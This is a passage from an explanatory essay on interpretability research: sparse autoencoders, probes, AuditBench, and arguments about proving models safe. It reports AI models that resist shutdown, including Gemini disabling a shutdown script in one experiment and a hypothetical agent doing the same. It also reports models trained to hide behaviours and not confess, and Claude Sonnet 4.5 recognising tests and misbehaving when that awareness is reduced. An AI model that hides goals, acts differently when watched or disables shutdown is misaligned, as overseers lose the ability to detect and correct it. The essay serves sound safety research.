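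The researchers expected the autoencoder to do better on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe can use any pattern that separates the training examples, including accidental ones. If all the harmless examples were questions, the probe might learn that question marks mean "harmless" and miss a harmful question. A detector that could use only a few features, such as ones for danger or violence, seemed less likely to make this mistake.

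Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and on similar prompts, and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature did not separate even the training prompts well. A combination of about 20 features did well on the training prompts and similar ones, but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

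Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had discarded information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, performance fell by only 0.002 on the similar prompts but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones. The dictionary may also lack the right features, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Smith and colleagues became unsure whether even a perfect dictionary should beat a probe on this task.

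The autoencoder did help with one thing, which was finding a fault in the training data. An early version of the data had the question mark problem, and the team noticed only because a feature for question marks was one of the best at separating the two groups. They fixed the data before training the final detectors, so the probe's excellent score may be partly due to the autoencoder. Kantamneni's team found similar faults without a dictionary, by looking at the texts that a probe scored highest.

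### Finding hidden behaviour

Probes had an advantage in that experiment because the researchers already knew what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a task with no labelled examples. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country. They also trained the models not to confess.

An investigator agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool:

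| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes opening words that the target must continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Changing the activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools involves looking inside the model. Sparse autoencoder features gave little benefit on any type of target. Some other tools that use activations helped on the easier targets, where the average success rate was 46.9 per cent with all five such tools and 40.2 per cent without them.

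This comparison is close to ideal because only the tool changed, but the catalogue it tested was fairly limited. The agent saw the most active features from one layer on 50 generic prompts, with no account of how those features form circuits. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence and still not help, because the agent rarely used it, could not pick out the useful parts, or failed to turn them into a guess. A better investigator might learn more from the same features.

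### Google DeepMind's change of course

Results like these led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025. In December it announced a broader change, from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems with whatever method works. The team now starts with a *proxy task*, a measurable problem in a current model that stands in for a problem expected in future ones. It develops complicated methods only if simple ones fail.

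The announcement's main example comes from Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed never to misbehave, but it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to make a *steering vector*, a list of numbers to subtract from its activations. Subtracting the vector made the model less aware that it was in a test, and it then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than the vector, which required very little understanding of the model. The vector itself could have caused some of the misbehaviour, but Google DeepMind thinks this is unlikely.

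The team also gave reasons for doubting that full reverse engineering would work soon. Autoencoders still leave large reconstruction errors, which are probably not just noise, because bigger dictionaries find new concepts in what smaller ones missed. Backup parts make ablations hard to interpret. Current models also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so a single answer can depend on thousands of steps. The team regretted spending much of 2024 on reducing reconstruction error, because it never knew how small the error had to be before the features became useful.

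Google DeepMind claims that an additional researcher would probably achieve more by working on specific problems, but it did not call for ambitious work to stop. It considers autoencoders good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model recognises a person's name. Others have continued the ambitious work, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported new work on sparse autoencoders in June.

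### The case for full understanding

Four days after the announcement, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small, possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugger lets the programmer see everything at once and notice assumptions they did not know they were making. Full understanding would be most valuable when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model might be either honest or pretending to be.

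Gao also argues that understanding lasts longer. Future AI systems may be very different from current ones, and we can't tell when a safety method will stop working if we don't know why it works. A reader of his post adds that developers will be tempted to train models against whatever signal a simple method provides, and that the models could then learn to hide it.

He agrees that research needs measurable progress but would measure the quality of explanations. One of his measures is how well a model performs when its activations are replaced with ones predicted from their descriptions. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has thought of, so researchers have to use weaker ones and gradually make them stricter. As evidence of progress, he notes that the indirect-object circuit of 2022 had 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels, while his team explained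 behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is less impressive because the newer circuits come from models trained to be easy to interpret.

Other defenders object to judging research by its immediate uses at all. One reader replied to Google DeepMind that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers keep only the methods that beat simple alternatives, they will end up with whatever passes that test, whether or not it helps them understand anything. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, adds that biologists study systems that are much harder to work with than neural networks, which people built and can rerun exactly.

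A sceptical reader of Gao's post doubted that the goal makes sense, because a capable model contains much of the world's detail and no person could keep it all in mind. The reader argued that looking up only the details relevant to one question would not help, since anything hidden elsewhere in the network could make the answer wrong. If the aim is only to get a more reliable answer than simple methods give, the reader saw little difference between this work and pragmatic work.

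The experiments show that current catalogues add little to several practical tasks. They cannot show whether a much better catalogue would add more, and Gao's argument depends on that. But defenders also need to say what result would prove them wrong. The claim that a catalogue will be useful once it is complete is hard to test when no one has completed one for even a 432-parameter network. The two camps already agree on a reasonable test, which is to use the explanation to make a prediction that simpler methods would not make, and then check it. Gao's team did this when it predicted that long lists would cause its bracket-counting model to make errors.

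### Removing German from a small model

A 2026 experiment at Goodfire shows how a catalogue can help someone change a model. It used the 67-million-parameter language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had split into subcomponents. The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German text while preserving its ability to predict English.

The usual low-cost way to retrain a model is *LoRA*, which adds a small adjustable matrix to each weight matrix. The simplest version has about 55,000 adjustable numbers in this model. The Goodfire researcher instead left all the subcomponents as they were and adjusted only how strongly some of them acted:

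W = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each multiplier m starts at 1, and a negative value reverses the subcomponent's effect.

The researcher began with the 16 subcomponents that seemed most relevant to German. Adjusting them damaged French, Spanish and Italian more than intended, and so did LoRA, because the instructions said to preserve English but failed to mention other languages. The problem was visible in the subcomponents' descriptions. Most of the 16 responded to foreign languages in general, and only one description mentioned German alone.

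Adjusting that one multiplier worked better. With about four tokens of German text, it raised the model's loss on German to 10.83, the same as guessing uniformly among all tokens, while adding less than 0.1 to its loss on English. LoRA needed 32 tokens to do this. The model's performance on French and Spanish barely changed. Its performance on Italian still got worse, and a closer look showed that the subcomponent was not purely German, so its description was incomplete.

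When the researcher applied LoRA only to the matrix containing the German subcomponent, LoRA still needed more German text than the single multiplier and still damaged the other languages, so knowing which matrix to change was not enough to match the multiplier.

The count of four tokens leaves out the German text used to split up the weights and write the descriptions. The researcher acknowledged this and called the comparison a kind of cheating. The method also can't teach a model anything new, since it only strengthens, weakens or reverses what is already there. The experiment also left out an obvious comparison: running LoRA again with French, Spanish and Italian added to the text on which it must preserve the model's behaviour. That would probably fix the mistake once someone had noticed it. The catalogue's advantage is that it helped someone limit damage they had not thought to test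 for, though this is one example in a very small model.

### Ruling out dangerous behaviour

The most ambitious use of a catalogue would be to show that a model will never do something, such as deliberately deceive people. Testing alone can't do this. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a complete list of features might make it possible, since researchers could check every item on the list. Researchers now call this idea *enumerative safety*. The argument has four premises:

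1. The catalogue contains every feature that the network uses.
2. Each description is correct on every input, including unfamiliar ones.
3. The network can behave dangerously only by using a feature, or a circuit, that a reader of the catalogue would recognise as dangerous.
4. Readers have checked the whole catalogue and found nothing of that kind.

If all four are true, the network will not behave dangerously on any input. Elhage and colleagues proposed a narrower claim, that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits, such as those that determine what the model tells the user. They narrowed it because a model needs some features related to deception to understand spy novels. Olah calls the whole idea vague and highly speculative, and points out that machine learning is normally concerned with average performance, while this claim is about the worst case.

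**Missing features.** Researchers can't easily check the first premise, because nobody has a list of a real network's features to compare with the catalogue. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented in 2026, avoided this problem by using artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading kinds of autoencoder found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, even though they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. The dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance. A good reconstruction is therefore not evidence of a complete list, though real activations may be easier or harder to split up than the artificial ones.

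**Knowledge that no feature represents.** Lewis Smith, who helped lead the harmful-request experiment, argues against what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, the idea that a network's whole computation consists of features that each have a simple meaning. He accepts that networks represent many things this way but doubts that they represent everything this way. AlphaZero may prefer one chess move to another because it searched through many possible continuations and the first move led to better results on average. No single part of the program need contain the reason for that preference. A bacterium also acts as if it wants to reproduce without representing that goal. If a network could pursue a harmful goal in this way, no feature would represent the goal and the third premise would be false.

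Smith also expects some features to make sense only as part of a larger process. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Someone trying to describe such a feature from the texts that activate it would probably fail, so the second premise is also doubtful. These arguments are about what could happen, and Smith does not present a language model that hides a goal. They undermine a guarantee, which has to cover every possibility, but they do not make features useless for finding examples of bad behaviour.

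**Circuits that are harmless separately can be harmful together.** An agent might have one circuit for finishing its tasks and another for removing obstacles. Both are useful, but together they could lead it to disable a shutdown script. Gemini's behaviour in the shutdown experiment had a similar explanation at the level of instructions, since it was trying to finish some maths problems. A reader who approved every circuit separately would miss such cases, and there are too many combinations to check by hand. The 9,972 subcomponents in Bushnaq's small model make about 50 million pairs and 165 billion groups of three. A behaviour can also depend on many parts that each do very little. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) found signs of this in how models refuse harmful requests, where removing any one feature often changed little.

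A catalogue that explained 99.9 per cent of a model's answers would be far better than any that exists. But it would leave 1,000 answers in every million unexplained, and a failure that happens once in a million answers could easily be among them.

The remainder may also contain the abilities that matter most. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published debate between researchers, gives an example. Suppose a crude method of predicting text has a loss of 7, a weak model 2.1 and a strong model 2. An explanation that recovers 98 per cent of the strong model's advantage over the crude method also has a loss of 2.1. It predicts text no better than the weak model, so it could leave out everything that makes the strong model more capable. One participant estimated that losing about 2 per cent in this way would turn GPT-4 into GPT-3.5, and thought explanations of large models would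 need to recover about 99 per cent. Another replied that the difference between two such models probably lies in a few places where only the better one is right, so researchers could concentrate on those. That participant still thought enumerative safety would need about 99.9 per cent.

### What a partial catalogue could still do

A few circuits may perform most of a network's computation. If a fifth of the circuits performed four-fifths of it, describing that fifth would be worthwhile, and a complicated behaviour such as sustained deception would probably have to use some of those circuits. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda in July 2025, describes the hope as detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time, with other safety methods filling the gaps.

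Whether a partial catalogue is enough depends on what it is used for. Suppose a harmful plan uses ten features, and the catalogue has a 90 per cent chance of containing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it contains at least one of them is almost exactly 100 per cent, so a reader who would be suspicious of any of the ten has a very good chance of noticing the plan. The chance that it contains all ten is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. A partial catalogue can therefore be good for detecting problems but bad for proving that there are none.

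The real chance of an alarm would be lower, because the gaps in a catalogue are not random. Templeton and colleagues found that rarely mentioned concepts were less likely to have a feature, and dangerous plans may involve them. Most of the ten features might also look innocent. "Most of the work" usually means most of the reduction in loss, which comes largely from common words and grammar. A circuit that matters once in a million tokens contributes almost nothing to that reduction, even if it is dangerous.

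### Questions to ask of a published catalogue

- Is its coverage a share of the network's parts or of its behaviour, and on which inputs?
- Did the makers test the descriptions on weak activations and close alternatives, or only on strong activations and random text?
- Would the same method produce the same entries if someone ran it again?
- How much worse does the model get when activations predicted from the descriptions replace all the real ones at once?
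- Which task did the catalogue improve, and how well did the best simpler method do on that task?
- Does the stated cost include the data and computing power that went into making the catalogue?
- If the makers say that some behaviour is absent, could it be in the part they have not explained?
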